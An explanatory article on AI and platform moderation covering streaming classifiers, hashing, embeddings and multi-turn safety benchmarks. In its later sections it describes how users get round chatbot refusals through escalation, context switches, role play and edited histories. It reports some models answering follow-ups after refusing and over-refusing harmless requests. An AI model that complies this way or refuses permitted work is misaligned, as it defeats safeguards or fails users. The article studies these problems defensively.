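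It is also unclear how much the first set tests the way the model handles audio. OpenAI transcribed the real recordings before generating the answers, and a model working from transcripts would have had no information about tone of voice. For the synthetic set, OpenAI used the speech itself as input.

These scores measure whether the model's answers were safe, not the catch rate of the live checks. OpenAI's human testers likewise attacked the model with the system-level safeguards switched off. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses in the model, but it can't show how quickly the checks interrupt an answer or how often they cut off a harmless one. OpenAI has since published a card for a successor, GPT-Live-1.1.

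### Using an expensive check only where it is needed

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers face a similar timing problem with text, since users read the answer as Claude writes it. The first version, from 2025, had one filter for the request and another for the answer. The answer filter updated its score with each new piece of text, so it could stop Claude mid-sentence. To train the filters, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of what they should allow and block, and used language models to generate examples from it, including translations and rewordings.

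In Anthropic's tests with hostile prompts, the filters cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%, which is a lot for a company that pays for it on every request.

For the later version, Cunningham and colleagues switched to judging the request and answer together, because people had got past the older filters with answers that looked harmless out of context. A joint check has more text to process, so they reduced the computation it needed in two ways.

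One is a cascade. A cheap filter checks all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive filter. Suppose the cheap filter costs 1 unit per exchange, the expensive one costs 100, and 2% of exchanges go on to the second stage. The average cost is

1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units

instead of 100. The cheap filter can afford to be suspicious, because a false alarm at this stage leads only to a second check and the user never notices it.

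The other is a probe, a very small classifier that uses the vectors Claude computes anyway while it is writing. For a vector h, a probe calculates

score = w · h + b

where training sets the weights w and the number b. This takes almost no computation compared with running a separate language model. A combination of probes and separate classifiers worked better than either would on its own. The finished system needed about a fortieth of the computation of Cunningham and colleagues' first joint filter.

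A probe could also help catch blocked content in screenshots, because a vision-language model's vectors combine the picture with the typed text. A developer would still have to test the probe on pictures, since one trained on typed requests might fail on pictures for the same reasons that refusals do.

A cascade and OpenAI's pair of image checks combine their parts in opposite ways. OpenAI blocks a picture if either check objects. A cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages object. If two checks catch shares r₁ and r₂ of the harmful items, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

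either check can block: share caught = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

both checks must agree: share caught = r₁ × r₂

The same formulas give the rate of false blocks, with r₁ and r₂ now standing for the share of harmless items each check flags. If two checks each catch 90% of harmful items and flag 1% of harmless ones, the first arrangement catches 99% of harmful items and wrongly blocks about 2% of harmless ones. The second arrangement catches 81% and wrongly blocks 0.01%. A developer can recover most of the lost protection in a cascade by setting the first stage to flag far more items, but anything that stage lets through never reaches the second stage.

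### Delay, cost and false blocks

Every design adds some delay, which depends as much on the order of the checks as on their number. Suppose an image takes six seconds to generate, about the fastest time that OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) gives for the model's lowest quality setting, and that a check on the prompt and a check on the picture take one second each. Run one after another, these steps take eight seconds. The service can save a second by checking the prompt while the image is being generated, but then it wastes computing on the start of any picture whose prompt fails the check. It can't do the same with the check on the picture, which needs a finished image.

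A guard model that reasons in writing is slower still. If it writes 200 words or word fragments at 100 a second, the user waits two seconds for the label. That delay may not matter for an uploaded photo, but it would be too long in a spoken conversation. A live service therefore needs a faster check or has to let the conversation continue while the slower check runs.

False blocks become the larger problem as a service grows. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those break the rules, but suppose it's one in 10,000, and that the checks catch 96.1% of them while wrongly blocking one harmless picture in a thousand. In a typical week,

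- 400,000 pictures would break the rules, and the checks would stop 384,400 of them
- 15,600 forbidden pictures would reach users
- the checks would wrongly block about 4 million harmless pictures.

More than nine in ten blocks would then be mistakes, even though the checks wrongly block only 0.1% of harmless pictures. The filter's F1 would be about 0.16, but on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless pictures it would be 0.98. A high F1 on a balanced benchmark therefore poorly predicts users' experience of a filter, and a developer should look for the false block rate on ordinary traffic instead. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report this rate, and their tests contain only hostile prompts.

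A false block on the answer is also more annoying than one on the request. The user has already waited for the picture, the company has paid to generate it, and the user can't see it to judge whether the block was fair. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes asking for six pictures and getting none. The error message gave the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". The developer complained that either the model was producing bad pictures or the filter was stricter for outside developers than for ChatGPT's own users.

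The developer can't tell from the error message whether the check correctly caught sexual content that the generator had added to an innocent request, or wrongly blocked harmless pictures. Only OpenAI has the pictures, so the developer's practical options are to contact support, as the message suggests, or to change the prompt and pay for another attempt.

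## Recognising blocked content when it is sent again

When a service blocks something, it can store a fingerprint of it, compare later items with that fingerprint, and block any that match without judging them from scratch. This only works for material the service has already caught. The service must also decide how different two items can be and still count as the same.

### Exact hashes

An exact hash, also called a cryptographic hash, turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, while changing one byte produces a completely different one. MD5, an old hash function, turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a string that starts with 9e107d9d. If a full stop is added, the string starts with e4d909c2.

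Accidental false matches practically never happen. *SoK* (2023), a survey of moderation for encrypted messaging, estimates that a service checking 4.5 billion images a day would run for longer than the age of the universe before getting one. Checking is also fast, because the program only looks up a string in a list. But saving a picture again with slightly different compression changes its bytes, so the copy no longer matches even if it looks the same.

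A service can catch some altered copies with exact hashes by converting items to a standard form before hashing them. If it strips punctuation from typed text, for instance, the two fox sentences match, but a sentence with different words still won't.

### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like, so a small change to the picture should change only a few bits of the hash. A toy version might divide a picture into eight blocks and measure the brightness of each. It writes 1 for every block brighter than the median and 0 for the rest. To compare two pictures, it counts the bits that differ, which is called the Hamming distance. Here it compares four versions of an invented picture of a garden shed:

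| Picture | Brightness of the eight blocks | Hash | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 210, 190, 60, 40, 180, 120, 90, 30 | 11001100 | 0 |
| Brighter copy | 228, 212, 79, 62, 199, 138, 112, 51 | 11001100 | 0 |
| Copy with a white label in one corner | 210, 190, 60, 40, 180, 120, 90, 250 | 11001001 | 2 |
| A different picture | 50, 200, 170, 80, 40, 190, 60, 150 | 01100101 | 4 |

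The label covers one block but changes two bits, because it also raises the median. If the service accepts a distance of up to 2 as a match, it recognises both copies and rejects the different picture. With a limit of 0 it would miss the copy with the label, and with a limit of 4 it would also match the different picture.

Eight bits are far too few for real use. PDQ, a widely used hash that Facebook developed, has 256. According to one version's documentation on the software directory pkg.go.dev, PDQ shrinks the picture, converts it to grey, and blurs it down to a grid of 64 by 64 points. It then measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark in the grid and compares each with the median to set one bit. The recommended limit for a match is 31 differing bits.

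McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, altered 250,000 photos in several ways and measured how far the hashes moved. These are their averages for PDQ, converted to bits:

| Compared with the original photo | Average number of bits that differ, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Heavily compressed copy | 2 |
| Copy enlarged by half | 6 |
| Copy with a watermark in the corner | 26 |
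| Copy with 5% cropped from each side | 83 |
| Copy with a black border | 101 |
| Unrelated photo | 128 |

A limit of 31 therefore catches nearly all the compressed and enlarged copies and almost none of the cropped ones. Watermarked copies vary a lot, so many would exceed the limit even though their average doesn't.

Perceptual hashes work poorly on pages of text. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, notes that two scans of the same page often get different hashes because of scanner noise and slight distortion. A hash of a screenshot also can't match the original typed message, because typed text has no image to hash. The service would first have to run OCR on the screenshot or render the typed message as an image.

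### What a looser limit costs

Raising the limit to about 83 bits would catch just under half of McKeown and Buchanan's cropped copies. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) tested PDQ at that limit and found that 1% of harmless images matched something on its list. At that rate, the gardening forum, with 1,000 harmless pictures a week, would get ten false matches, which a moderator could check. A service with 4.5 billion harmless images a day would get 45 million false matches a day. At the lowest false match rate that *SoK* found for any perceptual hash, about 3 in 100 million, the same service would get about 135 a day.

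The error rate also depends on the length of the list, since each new picture has another chance of a false match with every stored item. If the chance per comparison is p and the list holds N items, then

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)^N

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) recommends a false-match rate of one in 10 million comparisons or lower for a service with millions of stored items. At one in 10 million, 1% of new pictures would wrongly match a list of 100,000 items, and 21% would wrongly match a list of 2.4 million. A large service that blocks automatically therefore needs a much lower rate.

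False matches tend to come in groups, although the formula assumes they are independent. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image collection, found that a common 64-bit hash gave nearly the same result for a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each on a plain background. A service that blocked one picture with that layout could also block many unrelated ones.

A strict limit misses some true duplicates. *Dataset Collections* (2026), on duplicates among medical scans, reports that 99% of the pairs under its limit were true duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the sampled pairs above it. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project on pictures from digitised books, chose its limit of 16 bits out of 144 by maximising the F1 score on labelled examples. That method is reasonable for tidying a library, but a moderation service would need to test its limit on ordinary traffic.

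### Embeddings

An embedding is a vector that a model computes to represent what an item means. Unlike the other two fingerprints, it can in principle match a message with a paraphrase. The usual way to compare two vectors a and b is by the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the gardening forum has blocked an advertisement and compares five new items with it (the vectors are invented):

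| Item | Vector | Similarity to the blocked advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy Sproutomatic for bigger tomatoes" (blocked) | (3, 4, 0) | 1.00 |
| Screenshot of the same words | (3, 4, 1) | 0.98 |
| "Get larger tomatoes with Sproutomatic" | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 |
| "Don't buy Sproutomatic, it killed my tomatoes" | (3, 3, 2) | 0.90 |
| "The food with the dancing carrot does wonders for tomatoes" | (1, 4, 2) | 0.83 |
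| "When do daffodils flower?" | (0, 1, 3) | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the forum catches the screenshot and the close rewording but misses the dancing carrot. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 catches the carrot but also blocks the complaint. No threshold can catch the carrot without blocking the complaint, because the complaint is more similar to the advertisement than the disguised version is. The forum would need another check to determine what each message says about the product.

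To compare a screenshot with typed text, a service can extract the words with OCR and embed them, or use a model that gives a picture and its text similar vectors. One of the two OmniGuard projects also relies on this kind of model.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 21 image fingerprinting methods on altered copies. At a false match rate of one in 10 million comparisons, the best embeddings trained to detect copies found 75.5% of the altered images, while DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, found 65.0%. The researchers warn that general-purpose embeddings may match different photos of the same object, so a member's photo of a Sproutomatic packet could match the seller's. They didn't test text, so their figures don't measure how well embeddings recognise a paraphrase.

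The methods also work together. *Pixelis* (2026), a project on AI models that reason about images, first removed near-duplicates from its data with a perceptual hash, because hashing was faster. It then used embeddings with a threshold of 0.93 to find copies the hash had missed.

### How WeChat remembered images

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, combined several of these methods. The researchers sent images from one account and checked whether an account registered in mainland China could see them.

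Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018) examined WeChat Moments, a feature where people share posts with their contacts. It found two checks, one of which used OCR to block pictures containing certain combinations of words. The researchers took 876 combinations that WeChat blocked as typed text in group chats and put them into pictures. Only 309 (35%) triggered the filter on Moments. WeChat used a different word list for pictures, and the test compared group chats with Moments, so the low rate doesn't necessarily mean the OCR failed.

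The other check compared each picture with a blacklist of specific images. Citizen Lab's tests suggested that WeChat was not using a classifier to recognise forbidden subjects. The filter allowed the sample pictures that Tencent, WeChat's owner, used to advertise its own classifier. It also allowed all 15 blocked pictures that the researchers altered by moving pixels around in a way that kept the subject obvious, although a classifier would probably still have recognised them.

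These checks took several seconds, which was too slow for a live chat. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019) worked out how WeChat got round this:

1. WeChat's server computed the MD5 hash of each image.
2. If the hash was on a list of blocked files, the server didn't deliver the image.
3. If not, the server delivered it and put it in a queue for the OCR and visual checks.
4. If either check found a problem, WeChat added the hash to the list and blocked the same file next time.

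The researchers discovered this by changing only the hidden data in a blocked file, not the picture. The new file arrived the first time, but WeChat blocked it when they sent it again seconds later. To confirm that the list used MD5, they exploited a known weakness that lets someone create two files with the same hash. They sent a blacklisted picture, followed by their own logo in a file with a matching hash, and WeChat blocked the logo too.

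This design lets through the first copy of every new file but stops people from forwarding the same file widely. WeChat's Android app sometimes made the design more effective by re-encoding pictures before sending them. Pictures with the same pixels then became identical files, so one hash matched all of them.

Whether WeChat blocked an image also depended on where in the app someone sent it. Of 111 images that WeChat blocked somewhere, it blocked 109 on Moments, 109 in group chats and only 36 in one-to-one chats. WeChat kept separate lists of hashes for group and one-to-one chats, so sending a file in one didn't get it blocked in the other.

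An earlier Citizen Lab test found less filtering in group chats than on Moments, probably because the researchers had sent many of the images only once. Anyone testing a filter that recognises repeated content needs to send each item at least twice, and the first test can change the result of the second. These studies are several years old, and WeChat may work differently now.

### Copies of the Christchurch video

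In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook removed the video and stored a hash of it so that its systems would automatically remove visually similar copies. In the first 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked at upload, according to Sonderby's *Update on New Zealand*.

The upload check therefore stopped about 80% of the copies Facebook found that day. Its true catch rate was lower, because neither figure includes copies Facebook missed.

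In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen explains why about 300,000 copies of the video got past the upload check. Some people worked together to edit and re-upload the video in ways designed to defeat the matching. Many others changed it unintentionally by filming a television or recording their own screen. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions.

Screen recordings were especially hard to match, so Facebook began comparing soundtracks as well. Filming a television with a phone can change the angle, colours and edges of the picture but leave the sound much the same. Audio matching doesn't work if someone removes or replaces the sound.

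Facebook's classifiers had not detected the original livestream. Rosen attributes this to a lack of similar videos to train on and the difficulty of telling such footage apart from video games. Matching needs only one known copy, so it is useful for new kinds of material, but someone has to identify that copy first.

### Shared lists and tools since 2019

A video that one company blocks can appear on another's service within minutes. Facebook shared the 800 versions through a database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. Soon after the attack, Just Security's *Scramble to Erase New Zealand Attack Videos Exposes Pitfalls Too* reported that the database held over 100,000 hashed images and videos. By the end of 2025 it held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). The Christchurch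 label was on 90,772 of these hashes.

Nearly all the items in the GIFCT database are images or videos. Only about 200 are texts, all related to PDFs. A member could use the database to recognise a known propaganda poster, but it would be very little help with a reworded manifesto. GIFCT plans to look into audio in 2026, seven years after Facebook used it for the Christchurch video.

Anthropic, Roblox and TikTok joined GIFCT in 2025, while X, a founding member, left. A company can join without checking uploads against the database, and GIFCT doesn't name any of the three new members among the companies using it or preparing to.

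Matching tools have also become easier to get. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced that anyone could use its photo and video matching software, partly so that different companies' systems could exchange hashes. According to Meta, Facebook's parent company, the collection now includes a ready-made moderation system and vPDQ, which compares videos by the share of frames that look alike. A small site no longer has to build its own matching software, but it still needs a good list of hashes to match against.

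### A match doesn't show why someone sent it

People resend blocked material for many good reasons. A journalist may report on it, a victim may attach it to a complaint, and a researcher may study it. Someone who receives an abusive message in a foreign language may ask a chatbot to translate it. In each case the fingerprint can match perfectly even though the sender's purpose differs from the original poster's.

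Some people shared the Christchurch video to denounce the attack, but Facebook banned it anyway, even as an excerpt in a news report. The sender's purpose didn't matter under that rule, so the matches were correct and any objection has to be to the rule. The same is true of child abuse images, where a good purpose hardly ever justifies posting another copy. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has human assessors view and grade every image before adding its hash to the list, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*.

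For most other material, the purpose does matter. The Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses, reported that YouTube's automated tools had removed over 100,000 of its videos, according to Just Security. Those tools may include classifiers as well as hashes, but a hash match alone can't show whether a video is evidence of a crime or propaganda for it.

The technology works just as well for a government that wants to suppress criticism. Citizen Lab found that Qzone, Tencent's blogging service, blocked a screenshot from a European news programme about an artist who had used a tractor to make a huge portrait of Xi Jinping. It also blocked a photo of the primatologist Jane Goodall with a baby chimpanzee, for no clear reason. WeChat didn't tell senders when it blocked an image, and the image still appeared on their own screens, so they had little reason to complain.

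Removing an image from WeChat's blacklist didn't fully unblock it. In May 2019, new copies of the famous photo of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square got through in one-to-one chats, but WeChat still blocked an old file whose hash had stayed on the list. Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) later found that Tencent also analysed files sent between accounts registered outside China and used them to build its censorship system. Tencent replied that its policies complied with the laws of every country where it operated, according to Inquirer Technology's *WeChat content outside China used for censorship*.

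One answer to the objection is to treat a match as a reason to look more closely. Adding a hash to GIFCT's database doesn't remove anything from other members' services, and each member decides what to do with a match under its own rules. GIFCT says a person reviews the item first. Meta can also set its system to add a warning screen or give a reviewer information instead of deleting a post. A chatbot could likewise pass a matching request to a guard model that reads the whole request, including the words "please translate this".

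Human review is slow, however, and YouTube suspended it for flagged videos just after the Christchurch attack to remove copies faster. People can also put the wrong item on the list. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examines one such mistake. The cartoon showed Colombian police officers beating someone, and a reviewer mistakenly added it to a list of material from criminal organisations. Meta normally required two reviewers to agree before it added anything to that kind of list.

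Meta's software then removed copies of the cartoon across the platform, including one that a user had posted 16 months earlier. Of the 215 people who appealed, 210 won, but their appeals restored only individual posts and left the cartoon on the list that was causing the removals. The unusual number of successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but nobody had taken the cartoon off the list when the Oversight Board took up the case a month later.

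The Oversight Board recommended that frequent successful appeals lead to a review of the listed item itself. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker". After a small number of successful appeals, it stops enforcement against an item until someone reviews it. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt this. Meta also keeps lists of acceptable images that its software should leave alone.

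Meta refused to publish how often each list contains mistakes, arguing that the figures would be confusing without the context of its other checks. GIFCT's members can comment on hashes in the shared database. Only about 2% of the hashes have comments, and most comments so far agree with the labels. Some members also delete the original material after a set period, so they can no longer check whether the hash was right.

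## Remembering an earlier refusal within a conversation

Fingerprints only catch messages that resemble something already blocked. A follow-up in a chat can ask for forbidden content without resembling it, because the earlier messages supply part of its meaning. Suppose a member asks the gardening forum's chatbot how much Sproutomatic to give tomatoes, and the chatbot refuses. The member then uploads a photo of a watering can and asks how many capfuls of plant food to put in it. The forum allows that question about any other product, but answering it here would give the member the advice the chatbot just refused to give.

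### Conversations in pairs

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using conversations about everyday photos in which the user sends three messages. In the escalation setting, the first two messages are harmless and the third reveals a harmful aim. In the context-switch setting, the user states the harmful aim first and then asks two questions that look harmless on their own.

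Each harmful conversation is paired with a harmless one about the same photo. Escalation pairs differ only in the third message, and context-switch pairs only in the first. In the forum's case, the harmless conversation would open with a question about seaweed feed, and the later messages about the watering can and the capfuls would be the same.

Liu and colleagues give the size of the collection as 12,032 dialogues and 18,048 test questions, but an appendix describes the 12,032 as dialogue turns. The appendix is probably right. The 752 photos, two settings and two formats (with the photo and text only) make 3,008 pairs of twin conversations, or 6,016 conversations. Each pair contains four different messages, which makes 12,032 messages in total.

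### Why reading the last message isn't enough

Take any check g that judges the user's last message m₃ and the photo, but not the earlier messages. In a context-switch pair, both are the same for the two twins, so

verdict on the harmful conversation = g(photo, m₃) = verdict on the harmless twin

The correct verdicts for the two conversations in a pair are opposite, so g gets exactly one right, and its accuracy over all the pairs is 50%. Its catch rate equals its false block rate, so if it blocks 30% of the harmful conversations, it also blocks 30% of the harmless ones. Better OCR or a larger guard model can't help, because the input doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two conversations.

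A check that reads the last two messages fails in the same way, since those are identical too. Any check with a fixed-length window fails when the message that matters is further back. A check on the answer may do better, because the model wrote the answer with the first message in its context and may have responded to it.

In an escalation pair, the first two messages are identical and the last one differs between the twins. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the last message, but it does limit how early a system can act, because a model that refuses at the second message must also refuse the harmless twin.

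### How 15 models did

Chat models normally receive the whole conversation, so they can in principle tell the twins apart. Liu and colleagues tested 15 of them and had GPT-5-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5, for safety in the harmful conversations and for helpfulness in the harmless ones. They also asked each model to pick the user's aim from four options. These are the results for ten of the models, with the text-only and photo versions combined:

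| Model | Escalation: safety | Escalation: helpfulness | Context switch: safety | Context switch: helpfulness | Context switch: harmful aim identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.40 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.15 | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.77 | 3.04 | 4.22 | 3.16 | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.45 | 3.55 | 2.85 | 3.65 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.32 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 2.75 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.99 | 3.44 | 3.76 | 3.66 | 95% |
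| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.90 | 3.48 | 4.50 | 3.70 | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.25 | 3.53 | 3.57 | 2.78 | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.42 | 3.59 | 2.87 | 3.65 | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 2.49 | 3.23 | 2.27 | 3.19 | 80% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 2.48 | 3.30 | 2.10 | 2.97 | 41% |

GPT-5.2 was the best at treating the two sides of a context-switch pair differently, and it scored high on both. Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest under escalation, but it was much less helpful than GPT-5.2 to the innocent users in those pairs.

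GPT-4.1 picked the harmful aim from a list in 88% of the harmful context-switch conversations, yet its safety score was only 2.85. It often helped with aims it could identify when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain most of the failures. Some of the gap may come from the test, because picking an aim from a list is easier than noticing it unprompted.

Liu and colleagues print examples in which GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.2-90B refuse a question about performance-enhancing drugs and then answer follow-ups that serve the same purpose. They don't count how often this happens. Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, measured it for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as databases and email. They found that the strongest models rarely did this and weaker ones did it considerably more often.

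The two settings are hard to compare. Nine of the 15 models got a higher safety score for context switches, but the judge marked models down for refusing the harmless opening of an escalation, whereas a model should refuse the opening of a harmful context switch. Liu and colleagues also limited answers to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which would cut off some harmful instructions before they became useful. They checked the judge against people on 50 answers, and the average scores for GPT-4.1 differed by at most 0.04, though averages can be that close even when many individual scores differ.

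### What the picture changes

All seven GPT and Claude models were more careful with the photo than with a text-only version of the conversation. Several were also less helpful to innocent users, especially in context switches. Weaker models showed no consistent pattern.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that models refuse harmful scenes less often than harmful words, because these photos show ordinary scenes and the user types the harmful aim in both versions. The text versions are also vaguer, because an AI model wrote them under instructions to replace specific objects with general categories. A question about one particular rope might become a question about ropes in general, and it is reasonable for a model to be less cautious about the general question.

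*LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that pictures made answers more dangerous. The researchers had an AI attacker hold conversations with two vision-language models, collected 756 in which the attack worked, and then sent the messages again without their pictures. The number of turns rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for risk fell from 652 to 411. The attacker could use a picture in place of a sensitive word, so removing it often removed part of the request. The comparison also exaggerates the effect, because the researchers kept only conversations in which the attack had worked with pictures. Some answers would probably have been safer on a second try even with the picture.

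Neither experiment tests the simplest case on its own, in which a model refuses a typed request and the user sends the same words as a screenshot in the next message.

### Longer conversations

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMT*, took 2,000 harmful requests with pictures and had AI models expand each into conversations of two, four, six and eight turns. They then tested 17 models. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe answer from five of them:

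| Model | Single request | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 35.8 | 46.8 | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 32.2 | 33.9 | 36.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 10.7 | 19.1 | 30.2 | 35.3 | 42.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 12.7 | 22.1 | 39.5 | 38.2 | 43.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 41.4 | 42.4 | 54.1 | 51.5 | 54.2 |

All 17 models did worse at eight turns than on the single request, although five of them improved slightly between four turns and six. The study's design partly explains the jump from one request to two turns. Zhu and colleagues drew some of the requests from those that three models had already refused as single requests, which lowers the single-request figures. The conversations also used disguises such as role play. "Unsafe" includes some fairly mild failures, such as giving financial advice without a disclaimer.

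These conversations can't show whether a model remembers refusing, because the researchers rewrote any refusal in the AI-written history to keep the risk in the conversation. Each tested model therefore received a history in which the assistant had always cooperated. Zhu and colleagues suspect that models tend to continue such a pattern.

Asif and colleagues kept the refusals in the conversation and let an AI-simulated user react to them. Over conversations averaging 14.7 turns, GPT-4o carried out a forbidden action in 22% of cases, compared with 5% when the user had only one turn. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 2% of the longer conversations and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4%. When the simulated user couldn't see the agent's replies, the rates were 11% for GPT-4o and 1% for both Sol and Opus. A refusal evidently helps a persistent user decide what to try next, as the hash marks did for some Roblox users.

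### What a dialogue-level moderator reads and stores

A service can add a separate filter that judges the whole conversation instead of only the latest message. Huang and colleagues built one that receives the policy and the full history, including the model's answers and every picture. The pictures are numbered in order so that the filter can match a later remark to the right one. It rates the user and the assistant separately, names any rule each has broken and gives its reasons. If the user asked for something forbidden and the model refused, only the user is labeled "unsafe", so the service can record the attempt without treating the answer as a failure.

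Off-the-shelf filters may not accept this much input. Huang and colleagues couldn't use OpenAI's moderation service on the users' side, because it accepts only one image per call.

Zhu and colleagues trained a moderator that acts before the chat model answers. It infers what the user actually wants, looks up the safety rules for that subject and adds both to the chat model's instructions. This made most of the models they tried safer, but the two Llama models began refusing too often.

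Other designs avoid rereading the transcript. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, convert each message into a vector e and update a running state h:

h(now) = F(h(before), e(now))

The filter uses both the new state and the new message to decide whether to block. The state has a fixed size, so checking the tenth turn takes no more compute than checking the first. In a test with 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, this filter had an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian. But a moderator can't tell from the running state which message caused a block.

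*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tracks three quantities that are easier to interpret: how far the conversation has moved from its starting topic, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model's refusals are becoming less frequent. The risk score is a weighted average of the three, and the service intervenes when the score passes a threshold.

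| Moderator | Reads at each turn | Keeps between turns | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The whole conversation and all its pictures | Transcript and pictures | Rates user and assistant, with reasons |
| Zhu and colleagues | The conversation and its picture | Transcript and picture | Adds safety rules before the model answers |
| Albrethsen and colleagues | The latest message | A running state of fixed size | Labels the conversation harmful or harmless |
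| Mishra and colleagues | The latest turn and a summary | Three running measures | Triggers a warning, extra friction, a log entry or a stricter policy |

The simple weighted average barely worked on reworded test conversations. It scored a harmful conversation above a harmless one about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A trained version reached 92% on attacks written by people, while Qwen3Guard, a guard model that reads the full transcript, reached 99.7%. Llama Guard 3 also reads the transcript but reached only 69.5%, so having the history doesn't guarantee that a model uses it well.

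Test data can also easily make a moderator look better than it is. Mishra and colleagues point out that in one popular test collection, every harmful conversation has three user messages and every harmless one has a single message, so a program can get a perfect score just by counting messages.

Huang and colleagues' test has a milder version of this problem. Their moderator flagged 156 of 170 harmful users and none of 160 harmless ones (the counts follow from the published percentages). GPT-5-mini flagged 103 of the harmful users. But the harmless conversations came from a separate collection of ordinary chats about images, and ten of the twelve other models also flagged none of them. On VLGuard, a set of single requests with pictures, the published rates imply that their moderator flagged about 35% of the harmless requests, compared with about 2% for GPT-5-mini.

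### Defences built for single messages

Liu and colleagues also tried five existing defences on Qwen3-VL-8B. DPP adds a fixed piece of text to every message, and AdaShield adds a safety instruction chosen to suit the input. Self-Exam prompts the model to check whether its own answer is harmful. Immune uses a separate safety model to steer the choice of words, and CoT+Agg has the model reason step by step several times and combines the results.

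| Defence | Escalation: safety | Escalation: helpfulness | Context switch: safety | Context switch: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.42 | 3.59 | 2.87 | 3.65 |
| DPP | 3.74 | 3.57 | 4.05 | 3.84 |
| AdaShield | 3.49 | 3.49 | 3.89 | 3.64 |
| Self-Exam | 3.16 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 3.62 |
| Immune | 2.46 | 3.43 | 3.53 | 2.77 |
| CoT+Agg | 2.54 | 2.71 | 2.66 | 2.76 |

The two defenses that add text to the prompt did best, with almost no loss of helpfulness. However, with DPP the model identified the harmful aim in only 54% of the harmful context-switch conversations, down from 76%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model became more conservative without understanding the user better. Another possibility is that the added text interfered with the multiple-choice test.

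Self-Exam helped much less with context switches than with escalation. It has the model check only the answer, so in a context switch it can miss advice like "two capfuls".

### The cost of rereading, and histories that go missing

If each turn adds n vectors and the moderator rereads everything each time, then over T turns it processes

n × T × (T + 1) ÷ 2

vectors. Suppose a turn contains 200 vectors of text and a picture that takes up 1,000 (both numbers are invented). Reading 20 such turns once means processing 24,000 vectors, and rereading the conversation at every turn means processing 252,000. The computation grows faster still, because a standard language model compares each vector with those before it.

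A service can save the guard model's intermediate results from earlier turns, which avoids most of the repeated work but takes up memory for every open chat. It can also shorten the history; *Defensive M2S* (2026), for example, trains guard models on compressed conversations. Replacing each picture with a 100-vector description after the first reading would cut the total in the example from 252,000 to 81,000, but the service has to write the description before it knows which details will matter later.

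A filter that reads only the most recent turns uses less compute, but a user can get around it by waiting until the refused request is no longer among those turns. Keeping a short permanent note, such as "turn 1: asked for Sproutomatic dose, refused", would solve this with very little extra compute.

Users can also remove the refusal themselves. Many chat products let people edit an earlier message and continue from there, so the model receives a history without the original request or the refusal. Developers often have more control, because their program sends the whole history with each request and can leave out or rewrite any part of it. The conversations that Zhu and colleagues edited by hand show what a model might receive in that case.

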